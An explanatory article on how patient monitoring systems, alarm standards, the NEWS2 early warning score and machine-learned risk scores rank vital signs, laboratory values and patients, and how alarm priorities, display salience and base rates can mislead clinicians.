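# How patient monitoring systems rank vital signs and laboratory values for clinicians, and how the ranking can mislead

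## What do patient monitoring systems rank, and why must they rank at all?

A patient monitoring system is a set of devices and software that measures a hospital patient's condition and shows the results to clinicians. A bedside monitor displays heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from sensors on the patient's body. Bedside monitors usually send data to a central station, where staff can watch many beds at once. The system also includes the electronic health record, which holds laboratory values, and software that estimates a patient's risk from the recorded data. Each item the system measures, such as heart rate or blood potassium, is called a parameter.

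No clinician could read all the vital signs and laboratory values a monitoring system collects, so the system has to rank parameters and patients. If it ranks them badly, a nurse may respond to a harmless abnormality while a dangerous one goes unread further down the screen.

### How much there is to read

*Quantifying the volume of documented clinical information in critical illness* (Manor-Shulman, Beyene and colleagues, 2008) counted the items in the computerised records of one university-affiliated paediatric intensive care unit between 2000 and 2005. The median was 1,348 items per patient per day over 41,202 complete patient-days. The count rose by 26% during the study. It was higher, at 2,354, for children on a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs.

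Most of these items were neither vital signs nor laboratory values. *Volume of Clinical Information Generated in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009), a commentary on the study, reports that fluid balance made up 34% of the items, vital signs 17% and laboratory results 6%. Together, vital signs and laboratory results came to roughly 310 items a day. The commentary also calculates that a nurse going off shift, with 20 minutes to hand over a patient, would have about 674 new items from the preceding 12 hours to cover, or one every two seconds.

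The figure is two decades old and comes from a single unit. It counts documented items, although King, Cooper and colleagues cite it in *Using machine learning to selectively highlight patient information* as the number of data points a patient generates. Devices generate far more. *Health Care and Precision Medicine Research* describes an institution where a bedside monitor can transmit up to 892 channels, including device settings and other metadata, every one to five seconds.

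Doctors already cope by using only part of the patient record, so some ranking happens whether or not the software does any. *Data utilization for medical decision making at the time of patient admission* (2013) reports that over 25% of the clinical data available in the record went unused when doctors admitted patients to intensive care.

### The path of one measurement

*Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors in Improving the Safety* (Sowan, Reed and Staggers, 2016) includes part of the alarm log from a 20-bed transplant cardiac intensive care unit in Texas. Just after midnight on 20 April 2014, one patient's oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen) fell to 70%. This was below the bed's lower limit of 78%, so the bedside monitor raised an alarm, a signal that a parameter has met a preset condition. Three asterisks and a red message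 marked the alarm as the highest of three levels used by the manufacturer, Philips. The alarm ended after seven seconds, and eight seconds later a clinician pressed the silence button.

The manufacturer supplied the levels, colours and sounds, and only a Philips representative can change some of the settings. The limit of 78% was set locally. In the same unit, Sowan and colleagues found the lower limit for this alarm set anywhere from 50%, which they considered clearly unsafe, to 90%. They also found that a heart rate of 153 against a limit of 150 had low priority in some log entries and a higher priority in others. In the US, the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), a set of accreditation requirements in effect since January 2026, require each hospital to state in writing who has the authority to set alarm parameters, change them and switch them off.

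The measurement travels from the bedside to the central station, which ranks it against all the others. The Philips station announces unacknowledged red alarms before yellow ones, and yellow ones before technical faults such as a loose electrode. The software also sorts heart-rhythm alarms into three chains and announces only the most serious alarm in each. The others go to a drop-down list of at most ten entries behind an arrow on the screen, so a nurse who doesn't click the arrow won't know they exist. The manufacturer sets this order by default.

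Monitor readings next go to the electronic health record, and a nurse often decides which ones are recorded. Some hospitals send the data automatically, but most often a nurse reads the monitor and enters the numbers. *Development and Comparative Performance of Physiologic Monitoring Strategies in the Emergency Department* (Kim and Jin, 2022) compared monitor data with nurses' charting for 25,751 visits to the emergency department of one academic hospital. Nurses charted 13.3% of new episodes of low oxygen saturation, with a median delay of 67 minutes, and 25.7% of new episodes of low blood pressure, with a median delay of 15 minutes. The saturation figure is less alarming than it sounds because a one-minute average just under 95% counted as an episode. The blood-pressure figure is harder to excuse because the threshold was a mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg, which usually worries doctors.

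Values that do reach the record can also differ from the monitor's. *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* (Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues, 2026) studied 27 ventilated children. Nurses charted their vital signs every one to two hours, while a separate system stored the monitor's output as often as every five seconds. The charted and stored values differed by a median of 2 percentage points for oxygen saturation and 11 beats per minute for heart rate. The largest heart-rate gap was 87 beats per minute.

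A prediction model may then estimate the patient's risk. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-learning model for general wards. eCARTv5 recalculates a patient's risk whenever a new observation enters the record, and saves the score there. If a parameter has no new value, the model uses the last one. It drops blood gas and lactate values after 24 hours, but keeps using an old oxygen saturation until someone charts a new one. A seven-second fall in saturation to 70% doesn't affect the score if no one charts it.

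The clinician's phone comes last. Philips' *Alarm management*, a 2016 product brochure, describes software that forwards alarms to the caregiver assigned to the bed and, if necessary, up a three-level escalation path that the hospital designs. Hospitals and vendors can be much more selective. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* recommends sending only life-critical events to phones, and all its examples are heart rhythm disturbances. One wearable system covered in the review *From perception to response* notifies the nurse's mobile device only after a parameter has been out of range for 14 minutes, then repeats the reminder until the nurse acknowledges it.

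So the saturation of 70% had the highest possible priority at the bedside but could easily have had none two steps later. Each step applies its own rule to whatever the previous step let through, and the rules don't have to be consistent with each other.

### Alarms, parameters and patients

Talk of "prioritisation" in this field can refer to three different orderings, and a system may do well at one and badly at another.

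When several alarms occur within seconds of each other, the ranking determines which one sounds. The central station ranks alarms this way, but only for the devices connected to it. Acute inpatient units in US hospitals use more than 20 kinds of device that can raise an alarm or alert, according to *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, and most of these signal independently of one another. No software ranks the infusion pump's alarm against the ventilator's, so the nurse has to do it by ear.

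For a single patient, the system ranks parameters by showing some values at the top of the screen or in bold. King and colleagues trained models to do this for intensive care patients with acute kidney or respiratory failure. Intensive care doctors reviewed past cases and ticked the items they would want for presenting the patient at morning rounds, and the models learned to predict which items they would tick. In a test on new cases, the doctors wanted 52% of the highlighted items, compared with 15% for random highlighting. The models found 77% of the wanted items among the data they covered, but only 43% of those in the whole record. In 13 of 72 cases, the reviewer judged that missing the unhighlighted data would have had a major impact on care. These models rank values by relevance to a summary, which can be high even when a value isn't urgent.

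Across a ward, monitoring systems rank the patients themselves. Yakob, Laliberté and colleagues (2024), in *Data Representation Structure to Support Clinical Decision-Making in the Pediatric Intensive Care*, observed a Montreal unit where the wall display arranged patients by room and the morning handover generally covered children being discharged before the critically ill. Doctors there asked for an index that would sort patients by stability. The resulting prototype, based on interviews, has separate screens for the unit, the patient and the body system. Many hospitals already sort patients with an early warning score, which uses several parameters to estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate.

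Confusing these orderings leads to wrong conclusions. For example, the only alarm sounding on a ward may be for a patient who is about to go home, even though another patient is at the top of the risk list.

### Priority, salience and misleading salience

Priority is the urgency that a system assigns to an alarm, a parameter or a patient. It can depend on threat to life, departure from trend and past review. A system may rank a value higher the sooner the patient could come to serious harm, and the further the value lies from the patient's earlier values, even if it is still within the normal range. It may rank the value lower once a clinician has seen it or dealt with it, provided nothing has changed since.

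Salience is how strongly an item on a display attracts attention through its position, colour, size, motion or sound. Ideally, an item's salience matches its priority, and its priority depends on what the patient needs.

Suppose that a woman on a surgical ward has a blood potassium of 3.3 mmol/L, slightly below the normal range. The record prints it in red at the top of her results, where it has been since the morning, although a doctor saw it hours ago and prescribed a supplement. Over the same hours her breathing rate has climbed from 14 to 19 to 26 breaths per minute. Her monitor has an upper limit of 30, so there is no alarm, and the 26 appears in the same small white digits as the 14 did. A doctor who glances at the screens sees the potassium and moves on. The breathing rate was the number to worry about. (In eCARTv5, the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours is among the most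 important of 97 predictors.)

This is misleading salience, in which the item that attracts the most attention is not the one that most needs it. Every component in the example worked as its makers intended. The record colours values outside the normal range and the monitor compares values with a limit, but neither uses the trend or the doctor's earlier review. The mismatch can also arise at the last step, when a system ranks the items correctly but the screen design draws attention to a less important one.

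### Why a good detector can give mostly false alerts

An alert, unlike a device's alarm, is a message from record software or a prediction model that prompts a clinician to check a patient or a value. Three measures describe how well alerts match events. Recall (or sensitivity) is the share of real events that the system flags. Specificity is the share of non-events that it does not flag. Precision (or positive predictive value) is the share of flags that correspond to real events.

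In a hypothetical ward, patients deteriorate on 20 of 1,000 patient-days. The monitoring system can give one alert per patient-day, and has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Deterioration | No deterioration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is 16 / 114, or 14%. Six alerts in seven are false, from a system whose recall and specificity both look respectable. The reason is the base rate, meaning how common the event is to begin with. Ten per cent of 980 uneventful days is a much larger number than 80% of 20 bad ones. In general, with *p* for the base rate:

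precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If the same system were used in a unit where patients deteriorate on 100 days in 1,000, it would give 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, so its precision would rise to 47% with no change to the software. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here because a system that never gave an alert would be right on 98% of the days in the first example.

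The same arithmetic applies to real scores. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six of them on 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses. It defined deterioration as death on the ward or direct transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. The National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can add up by hand, had a recall of 51.5%, a specificity of 94.5% and a precision of 9.5% at a threshold of 5 points. Its specificity is higher than in the invented example, but its precision is lower because only about 1 score in 90 preceded a deterioration. At nearly the same recall, eCARTv5 had a specificity of 97.2% and a precision of 17.3%. A gain of under three percentage points in specificity halved the rate of false alerts and nearly doubled precision. Some of the researchers have ties to the company that sells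 eCARTv5. In a larger sample of 21 hospitals, Churpek and colleagues found that its precision was 14.2% at a threshold of 97, compared with the 23.3% that Edelson and colleagues found.

"False" has a narrow meaning in these figures. An alert counts as false even if it leads a nurse to treat the patient on the ward and that treatment prevents a transfer to intensive care.

Recall also depends on whether it is counted per score or per admission. The 51.5% recall of the National Early Warning Score is per score. Per admission, the same threshold flagged 84.2% of the patients who deteriorated, because patients are scored many times during a stay and one high score is enough to flag them. It also flagged 31.8% of all admissions.

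## How do monitors and warning scores rank by threat to life?

Monitors rank alarms by threat to life, while warning scores rank patients. A monitor's manufacturer sets each alarm's priority in advance, based on what could happen to a patient if nobody responded. A warning score combines a patient's current measurements into one number, and a nurse should call a doctor when that number reaches a set threshold.

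### The alarm standard

IEC 60601-1-8, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets the rules for alarms on monitors, ventilators, infusion pumps and other electrical medical equipment. The current text combines the second edition, *Medical electrical equipment* (2006), with amendments from 2012 and 2020. Compliance is voluntary, but Edworthy (2023), in *Making it easier to listen to clinical alarms*, points out that manufacturers have an interest in complying because they need clearance from the US regulator to sell a device.

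To set a priority, the manufacturer considers how badly the patient could be hurt if nobody dealt with the cause of the alarm, and how soon the injury would occur. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2012) combines the two in a table, which the 2020 amendment left unchanged:

| Possible result if nobody responds | Immediate onset | Prompt onset | Delayed onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
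| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Discomfort or minor reversible injury | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

In the bottom right-hand cell, the manufacturer can use an information signal instead of an alarm. Staff must be able to tell this signal apart from a high- or medium-priority alarm.

The onset categories depend on whether staff have time to act. Harm is immediate if it can develop in a time "not usually sufficient for manual corrective action", prompt if there is usually enough time, and delayed if it takes longer. The category is based on when the injury occurs, even if it only becomes apparent later. For example, lack of oxygen can damage the brain within minutes, although the damage may not show until the patient wakes up.

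Under a literal reading, an immediate alarm is one that usually comes too late for a nurse to prevent the harm. A footnote to the table partly addresses this by saying that, where practicable, equipment that treats patients should have automatic safety mechanisms to stop it from causing immediate death or irreversible injury. This doesn't help with monitors, which only take measurements. If a patient's heart stops, a monitor can only sound an alarm.

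Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, a copy of the standard's explanatory notes, gives rough times and clinical examples:

| Onset | Time to injury or death | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Seconds to several minutes | No heartbeat (asystole); a heart that quivers without pumping (ventricular fibrillation); extreme lack of oxygen in the blood; sustained high airway pressure |
| Prompt | At least several to many minutes | Many other heart rhythm disturbances; high or low blood pressure; mild lack of oxygen; a pause in breathing, unless prolonged |
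| Delayed | Many minutes to hours | Failure of a pump that gives maintenance fluids or liquid food |

Ventricular fibrillation kills immediately, so its alarm has high priority. Low blood pressure is harder to rank. The harm begins promptly, so the priority is high if the manufacturer thinks it could kill the patient and medium if the likely result is a reversible injury. Either is possible, depending on the patient and how low the pressure is, so two manufacturers could apply the table correctly and give the same alarm different priorities.

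The notes advise manufacturers to give each alarm the lowest priority their risk analysis allows. They reserve high priority for the few conditions that need a response within seconds to a couple of minutes, and add that many types of equipment need no high-priority alarms. This doesn't quite match the table, which classes a condition that could kill in a quarter of an hour as prompt in onset and therefore high priority. The notes also tell manufacturers to consider how reliably an alarm detects the real event, so an alarm that is usually false may deserve a lower priority even if the condition it signals is dangerous.

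Restraint is needed because an alarm can take staff away from other patients. According to IEC, a high-priority alarm generally requires staff to stop what they are doing at once, whether the alarm is true or false. A nurse would have to break off even a sterile procedure on another patient. A medium-priority alarm leaves a minute or a few minutes to finish a brief task or find a colleague. A low-priority alarm shouldn't interrupt anyone and can wait until the nurse next checks the equipment. If nobody deals with it in reasonable time, the device should raise its priority.

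IEC's *Amendment 2* (2020) defines an alarm as "clinically actionable" if a panel of experts would agree that staff must act to prevent harm within the response time implied by its priority. By this definition, a high-priority alarm about a real problem that could have waited half an hour is non-actionable because its priority was too high, though most people would call it true but exaggerated.

The same amendment brings some laboratory values into the scheme. A message that a normal result has arrived is an "advisory", a type of information signal. If the result needs immediate clinical action, the message counts as an alarm condition and needs a priority. A dangerously high potassium would then have to get its priority from the same table as a stopped heart, at least where the software that delivers the result is part of a medical electrical system.

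A device usually gives every alarm of the same type the same priority, however far the value is past its limit. In the Texas alarm log, Sowan and colleagues show red alarms for oxygen saturations of 89% against a limit of 90%, 44% against a limit of 50%, and 0%, which was almost certainly a measurement fault. All three had the highest priority, although the first patient was mildly short of oxygen and the second, if the reading was right, was in extreme danger. Philips had set a single priority for this type of alarm, and the staff decided how ill a patient had to be to set it off when they chose the limits.

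### How an alarm's sound conveys its priority

Nurses often hear an alarm before they see it, so they need to judge its urgency from the sound. Under the 2006 version of the standard, the number of notes indicated the priority. PUI Audio's *Medical Buzzers IEC 60601-8 Application Guide*, from a manufacturer of alarm speakers, lists the cardiac alarm as C, E and G for medium priority and C, E, G, G and a higher C for high priority. There were eight melodies, one for each category of problem. According to Edworthy, nobody tested them on listeners before they became part of the standard. They shared a rhythm and usually a key and timbre, and people found them hard to learn and almost impossible to tell apart when two played at once.

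The 2020 amendment uses separate sounds for the cause and the priority of an alarm. An "auditory icon" indicates the cause by imitating a familiar sound, such as a heartbeat for a cardiovascular problem, a breath in and out for ventilation or a rattling pill bottle for drug delivery. An "auditory pointer", a short burst of pulses, indicates the priority and helps staff locate the device. The general alarm has only a pointer. The US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published *Alarm Sounds Review* (2018) during the drafting. It lists pointers for all three priorities but combines them with icons only for high and medium.

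Shin, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy*, describe the high-priority pointer as five fast pulses and the medium-priority one as three slower pulses. *Re-Sounding Alarms* gives the numbers as ten for high, three for medium and one for low, presumably because the group of five plays twice. PUI Audio adds the length of each pulse:

| Priority | Pulses | Length of each pulse |
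|---|---|---|
| High | 5, fast (or 10, if the group plays twice) | 25–75 milliseconds |
| Medium | 3, slower | 90–200 milliseconds |
| Low | 1 | 400–600 milliseconds |

These lengths don't overlap, so a listener can tell the priority from a single pulse. In the older tones, which the standard still permits, pulses last 75 to 200 milliseconds for high priority and 125 to 250 for medium and low. A pulse of 150 milliseconds could belong to any of the three, so the listener has to rely on the number of pulses and their spacing.

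Manufacturers can also use another technology, such as a synthesised voice, if they validate it. Under the amendment, a device that can store several sets of sounds "should" include the new set, although Edworthy calls this mandatory.

Most of the evidence for the new sounds concerns the icons. In an experiment described by Edworthy, who led the project that designed the icons, listeners identified them with at least 80% accuracy after hearing them once, whereas people who learned the old melodies were still struggling after ten rounds. That experiment used only high-priority alarms, so it couldn't show whether people can hear the difference between priorities. *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* (Edworthy, Talbot and Martin, 2025) tested 83 volunteers, with an average age of 20, who had to identify alarms while doing a memory task. Those who heard icons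 were more accurate than those who heard tones, and responded in just under 3 seconds on average, compared with 3.4 to 3.8 seconds for tones.

Shin and colleagues tested a pointer with added harmony, roughness and gliding notes, meant to indicate whether blood pressure was rising or falling and how serious the change was. While placing pegs in a board, 26 clinicians and 19 students identified 90% of these alarms correctly, compared with 80% for the researchers' earlier design, but they weren't significantly faster. The result shows that a pointer can carry more information. Neither design was the standard's plain pointer, so the study doesn't show how well staff understand the current one.

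The standard requires a device's high-priority alarm to sound more urgent than its own medium- and low-priority alarms, but not more urgent than another manufacturer's medium-priority alarm. A nurse who hears alarms from two manufacturers' devices therefore can't safely assume that the more urgent sound comes from the patient in more danger.

Manufacturers have been slow to adopt the icons. Edworthy and colleagues report that in practice, breathing, oxygen and heart problems all set off the same general alarm. The nurse may hear how urgent the problem is but has to look at the screen to find out what it is.

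### What a central station does with simultaneous alarms

Three priorities aren't enough to rank every alarm, because one patient can set off several alarms of the same priority within seconds. The manufacturer has to add finer rules. In 2016, Sowan and colleagues described the rules used by the Philips Information Center iX, a central station.

Red alarms come before yellow ones, and technical alarms come last. Philips also divides yellow alarms into "long" and "short" and ranks the long ones higher. The least important technical alarms, such as those for a noisy heart signal, make no sound.

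The three chains of heart-rhythm alarms cover premature ventricular contractions (early extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers), beat detection, and heart rate. A new rhythm alarm goes straight to the drop-down list if a more serious alarm in the same chain is already active. If two equally serious alarms from different chains are active, the software announces the more recent one. Silencing an alarm stops the sound, but the message stays on the screen for as long as the problem lasts.

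Sowan and colleagues give the example of a patient who has two premature beats in a row, which sets off a paired-beats alarm. While that alarm is active, the monitor detects a pause, meaning that an expected heartbeat doesn't arrive. The pause has lower priority, so the nurse sees the paired-beats message on the station's main screen but no sign of the pause.

The danger depends on how long the pause lasts and whether it recurs. A long enough pause would trigger a red alarm for asystole, which outranks both of the others. Recurring short pauses are a bigger concern because they may never last long enough to trigger that alarm, and they can be a sign that the heart's electrical conduction is failing. A doctor would want to know about them. The audit log would contain every one, but nobody uses it to watch a patient.

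The example is also a little puzzling. The chain names suggest that a pause belongs with beat detection and paired beats with premature contractions, so the two shouldn't be ranked against each other. Sowan and colleagues don't list the alarms in each chain. They describe one product as it was in 2016, and a hospital with a later version should check that version's manual before assuming that its station hides the same alarms.

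Ranking technical alarms low carries its own risk. In the Texas log, a clinician silenced an alarm for a saturation of 70%, and 24 seconds later the same bed raised an alarm because the heart electrodes had come off. The fault lasted 15 seconds and ranked below every yellow alarm in the unit, including one for a minor rise in blood pressure. A loose electrode does no direct harm and is usually trivial, but while the electrodes are off, the monitor can't detect ventricular fibrillation from the heart's electrical signal, so the patient loses the protection of the highest-priority alarm.

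### Applying the scheme to the whole record

A central station ranks what its monitors detect, while AlertWatch AC, a commercial system for wards and intensive care, applies the same severity and onset categories to data from the whole electronic record. Colquhoun, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care*, describe how the system works. Some of them work for the company that makes it.

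The software collects laboratory results, nurses' charting, medication records, diagnoses and live data from monitors and ventilators. It uses moving medians of the live data, so that a single stray reading has little effect. It can generate 48 different alerts from these data. Each has a priority of high, medium, low or information only, and an onset of immediate, prompt or delayed. The designers added a fourth onset category, "none", for alerts that don't fit the other three.

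Some alerts only compare a value with a limit. One fires when a chest drain collects more than 300 ml in an hour, a possible sign of bleeding. Others depend on several kinds of data. If a nurse gives insulin and no glucose result appears within an hour, the system sends a reminder to check the patient's blood sugar. No bedside monitor could do this, because the alert is triggered by a missing measurement. Under the standard's table, a severe fall in blood sugar can cause irreversible injury, but a missing test is only a reason to suspect such a fall. The designers therefore have to judge how likely the harm is as well as how severe and how soon, and the table has no column for likelihood.

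Informational alerts appear on the screen in black and more important ones in red. The most serious flash red and can page a clinician. The unit-wide view can also sort patients by acuity or alert activity. Hospitals set the limits at installation, and staff can change them for individual patients, so two hospitals with the same 48 alerts may rank the same patient differently. The paper describes a design and doesn't test whether the most urgent alerts are for the patients in most danger.

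### NEWS2: adding up points

An early warning score combines the problems that AlertWatch treats separately. The Royal College of Physicians published NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, in 2017, and hospitals throughout England use it for adults who aren't pregnant. A nurse measures six parameters, scores each from 0 to 3 and adds 2 points if the patient is receiving extra oxygen, for a maximum total of 20.

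| Parameter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | ≤8 | | 9–11 | 12–20 | | 21–24 | ≥25 |
| Oxygen saturation (%), scale 1 | ≤91 | 92–93 | 94–95 | ≥96 | | | |
| Oxygen saturation (%), scale 2 | ≤83 | 84–85 | 86–87 | 88–92, or ≥93 without extra oxygen | 93–94 with extra oxygen | 95–96 with extra oxygen | ≥97 with extra oxygen |
| Receiving extra oxygen | | Yes | | No | | | |
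| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | ≤90 | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | | | ≥220 |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | ≤40 | | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–130 | ≥131 |
| Consciousness | | | | Alert | | | Newly confused, responsive only to voice or pain, or unresponsive |
| Temperature (°C) | ≤35.0 | | 35.1–36.0 | 36.1–38.0 | 38.1–39.0 | ≥39.1 | |

Most patients are scored on scale 1 for oxygen saturation. Scale 2 is for patients whose lungs fail to clear carbon dioxide and whose doctors have set a target of 88–92%. Too much oxygen can harm these patients, so on scale 2 they gain points if their saturation is high while they are receiving oxygen.

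The score determines how often nurses measure the patient again and whom they call:

| Score | Minimum frequency of measurement | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 in total | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more |
| 3 in a single parameter | Every hour | The nurse informs the patient's medical team, who review the patient |
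| 5–6 in total | Every hour | The nurse immediately informs the medical team and requests an urgent assessment |
| 7 or more in total | Continuous | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment |

A man who is breathing 25 times a minute but is otherwise normal scores 3. A woman with a pulse of 95, a temperature of 38.4 °C and a systolic blood pressure of 108 also scores 3, with 1 point for each measurement. The nurse has to tell a doctor about the man and measure him again within an hour. For the woman, the nurse decides alone what to do, and the next measurements may be up to six hours away.

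The difference comes from a second rule that overrides the total. If *s*₁ to *s*₇ are the points for the seven rows that apply to a patient, then:

total = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₇

response = the more urgent of (the response to the total, the response to the largest single *s*)

On scale 1, there are 41 ways to distribute 3 points over the parameters, and only six of them put all 3 on one parameter. Without the second rule, those six would get the same response as the other 35. The argument for treating them differently is that one vital function can fail while the body still compensates elsewhere. A patient with a clot in the lungs may breathe very fast for hours while blood pressure and saturation stay normal. The total makes such a patient look well, because the normal values add zeros.

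The override takes up staff time because doctors must see patients with low totals, some of whom always breathe fast. A difference of one breath a minute can also decide whether a doctor is called. At 24 breaths a minute, the man would have scored 2 and stayed under the nurse's care. Staff often count breaths quickly by eye and can easily be off by one.

The surgical patient with the red potassium value, whose breathing rate rose from 14 to 19 to 26, would have scored 0, 0 and 3 for breathing on NEWS2. The rise to 19 would not have triggered a call to a doctor. The 26 would have, although her monitor's alarm was set to sound only at 30, but a nurse would have had to chart it first.

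Unlike the alarm standard, NEWS2 has no separate category for speed of onset. The measurement interval partly accounts for it, because leaving a patient for four to six hours means assuming that severe harm is unlikely before the next measurement.

### Learned risk scores

A group of experts can set the points in a score like NEWS2. For a learned risk score, a computer works out the weights from the records of past patients, using many more parameters than a nurse could add up. The general form is:

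*p* = *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

alert if *p* ≥ *t*

Here the *x*s are the patient's parameters, such as vital signs, laboratory values and age. The model *f* turns them into *p*, the estimated probability of a defined event within a defined time, such as death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The threshold *t* determines which patients trigger an alert.

One of the simplest models is logistic regression. It multiplies each parameter by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1:

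*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

During training, the computer adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit what happened to the past patients as closely as possible. Suppose this produced the following model, with invented weights. The model includes lactate, measured in mmol/L, which tends to build up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

*z* = −5.5 + 0.12 × (breathing rate − 16) + 0.03 × (pulse − 80) + 0.5 × (lactate − 1)

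For the man with a breathing rate of 25, assuming a pulse of 80 and a lactate of 1, *z* is −4.42 and the risk is 1.2%. A third patient, with a breathing rate of 22, a pulse of 100 and a lactate of 3, has a *z* of −3.18 and a risk of 4.0%. With a threshold of 3%, only the third patient causes an alert. NEWS2 would give the man and the third patient 3 points each but rank the man first, because his points all come from one parameter and NEWS2 doesn't include lactate.

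Logistic regression gives each extra breath per minute the same weight regardless of the patient's other readings. More flexible models, such as eCARTv5, can give a fast pulse more weight when blood pressure is low. eCARTv5 does this by combining many small decision trees, so nobody can check its calculation by hand.

The choice of threshold depends on what a missed patient costs compared with an unnecessary visit. Let *B* be the benefit of an alert for a patient who would have deteriorated, and *C* the cost of one for a patient who wouldn't. An alert is worth sending if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which gives:

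*t* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

A threshold of 3% therefore implies that one useful alert is worth about 32 useless ones. Any threshold implies a trade-off of this kind, though few hospitals would state it so bluntly. The formula only works if the probabilities are accurate, so that about 3 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 3% deteriorate.

Some scores also look like probabilities but are not. A nurse who read an eCARTv5 score of 97 as a 97% risk would greatly overestimate the risk, since most alerts at that threshold are false.

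A manufacturer following the alarm standard considers what would happen if nobody responded, whereas a model trained on hospital records is fitted to what happened to patients who were mostly receiving care. If a condition is fatal without treatment but ward staff always recognise it and treat it successfully, hardly any patients with it die or go to intensive care, so the model gives them a low risk score. That score is a correct forecast under existing care, but if staff took it as a reason to visit these patients later, it would stop being correct and patients could die.

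### What gets lost in a single number

A single score lets clinicians compare a patient who is short of breath with one who is confused, which no list of separate alarms can do. But it leaves out most of the information they need to act.

A total score hides the cause of a patient's abnormal readings. A patient on oxygen with a breathing rate of 22 and a saturation of 94% has a NEWS2 score of 5. So does a patient breathing air with a systolic blood pressure of 95, a pulse of 115 and a temperature of 38.5 °C. The first probably has a lung problem, and the second may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and need antibiotics quickly. On NEWS2's oxygen saturation scale 1, 152 different patterns of points add up to 5. Some systems restore part of the lost information by listing the parameters that contributed most to the score.

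A single probability also doesn't show how soon a patient may deteriorate. Two patients may each have a 10% risk of deteriorating within 24 hours, even if one would do so in the next ten minutes and the other tomorrow morning. The alarm standard would put them in different columns, but they tie on a list sorted by risk, so the nurse may well start with the less urgent patient.

The score also doesn't show how old its inputs are. A new eCARTv5 score may depend on an oxygen saturation measured during the previous shift.

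Finally, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a patient breathing air has a temperature of 39.2 °C, a saturation of 97% and otherwise normal values. The NEWS2 score is 2, all of it from the fever. The nurse gives paracetamol, and four hours later the temperature has fallen to 38.5 °C, which removes a point, but the saturation has fallen to 94%, which adds one. The score is still 2, so a chart of totals shows no change.

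## How does a system recognise a departure from the patient's own trend?

NEWS2 scores every adult against the same ranges, so it can miss a large change in one patient and react to what is normal for another. Suppose a man's systolic blood pressure is usually about 170 mm Hg and falls to 115 after an operation. Both readings score 0, but a drop of 55 could mean he is bleeding. A woman whose systolic pressure has been about 98 all her adult life scores 2 points every time a nurse measures it.

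*Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to improve the score, lists both faults: NEWS2 relies on the same normal values for everyone, and it ignores trends. To rank the man above the woman, a system needs data on what is usual for each of them and how much it usually varies.

### Distance from a personal baseline

The simplest method expresses a new reading as a distance from the patient's earlier readings:

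*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Here *x* is the new reading, *m* is the mean of the earlier ones and *s* is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the mean. If the man's earlier pressures had a standard deviation of 10, his *z* is (115 − 170) / 10, or −5.5. The woman's is about 0.

*Hospital Is Not the Home*, a paper on lessons from treating acutely ill patients at home, describes a test of this method on 28 hospital patients receiving CAR-T therapy. This cancer treatment uses modified immune cells and can set off a dangerous inflammatory reaction. An alarm set at two standard deviations above the patient's baseline temperature would have detected signs of the reaction a median of 184 minutes before standard nursing care did, compared with only 22 minutes for a fixed temperature limit.

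Temperature suits the method because it is fairly steady in a resting patient. With a more variable parameter, a limit of two standard deviations can produce many alarms. If the readings follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them will exceed the upper limit by chance. A monitor that takes one reading a minute would record about 33 of these a day from a patient whose condition hasn't changed.

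### Slopes and slow drift

A heart rate of 100 may matter more if it was 70 four hours ago than if it has been 100 all along, as *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) points out. A system can measure such a change by fitting a straight line to the readings in a recent window and taking its slope:

slope = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*x* − *x̄*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

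where *t* is the time of each reading, and *t̄* and *x̄* are the averages. Take the surgical patient whose breathing rate rose from 14 to 19 to 26, and suppose that a nurse counted it every four hours. The slope is 48 / 32, or 1.5 breaths per minute per hour. Even at the second reading, when NEWS2 still gave her 0 points for breathing, the slope was 1.25.

A slope doesn't measure the level, though. A patient whose breathing rate climbs from 8 to 20 breaths per minute over eight hours as an opioid wears off also has a slope of 1.5 per hour, but is getting better.

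The designer also has to choose the time window over which the trend is calculated. A single odd reading can distort the trend in a short window, while a long window can hide a sudden change by averaging it with older readings. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (2026) describes a model that uses both a fixed 15-minute window and one that starts where a statistical test finds that the trend changed direction.

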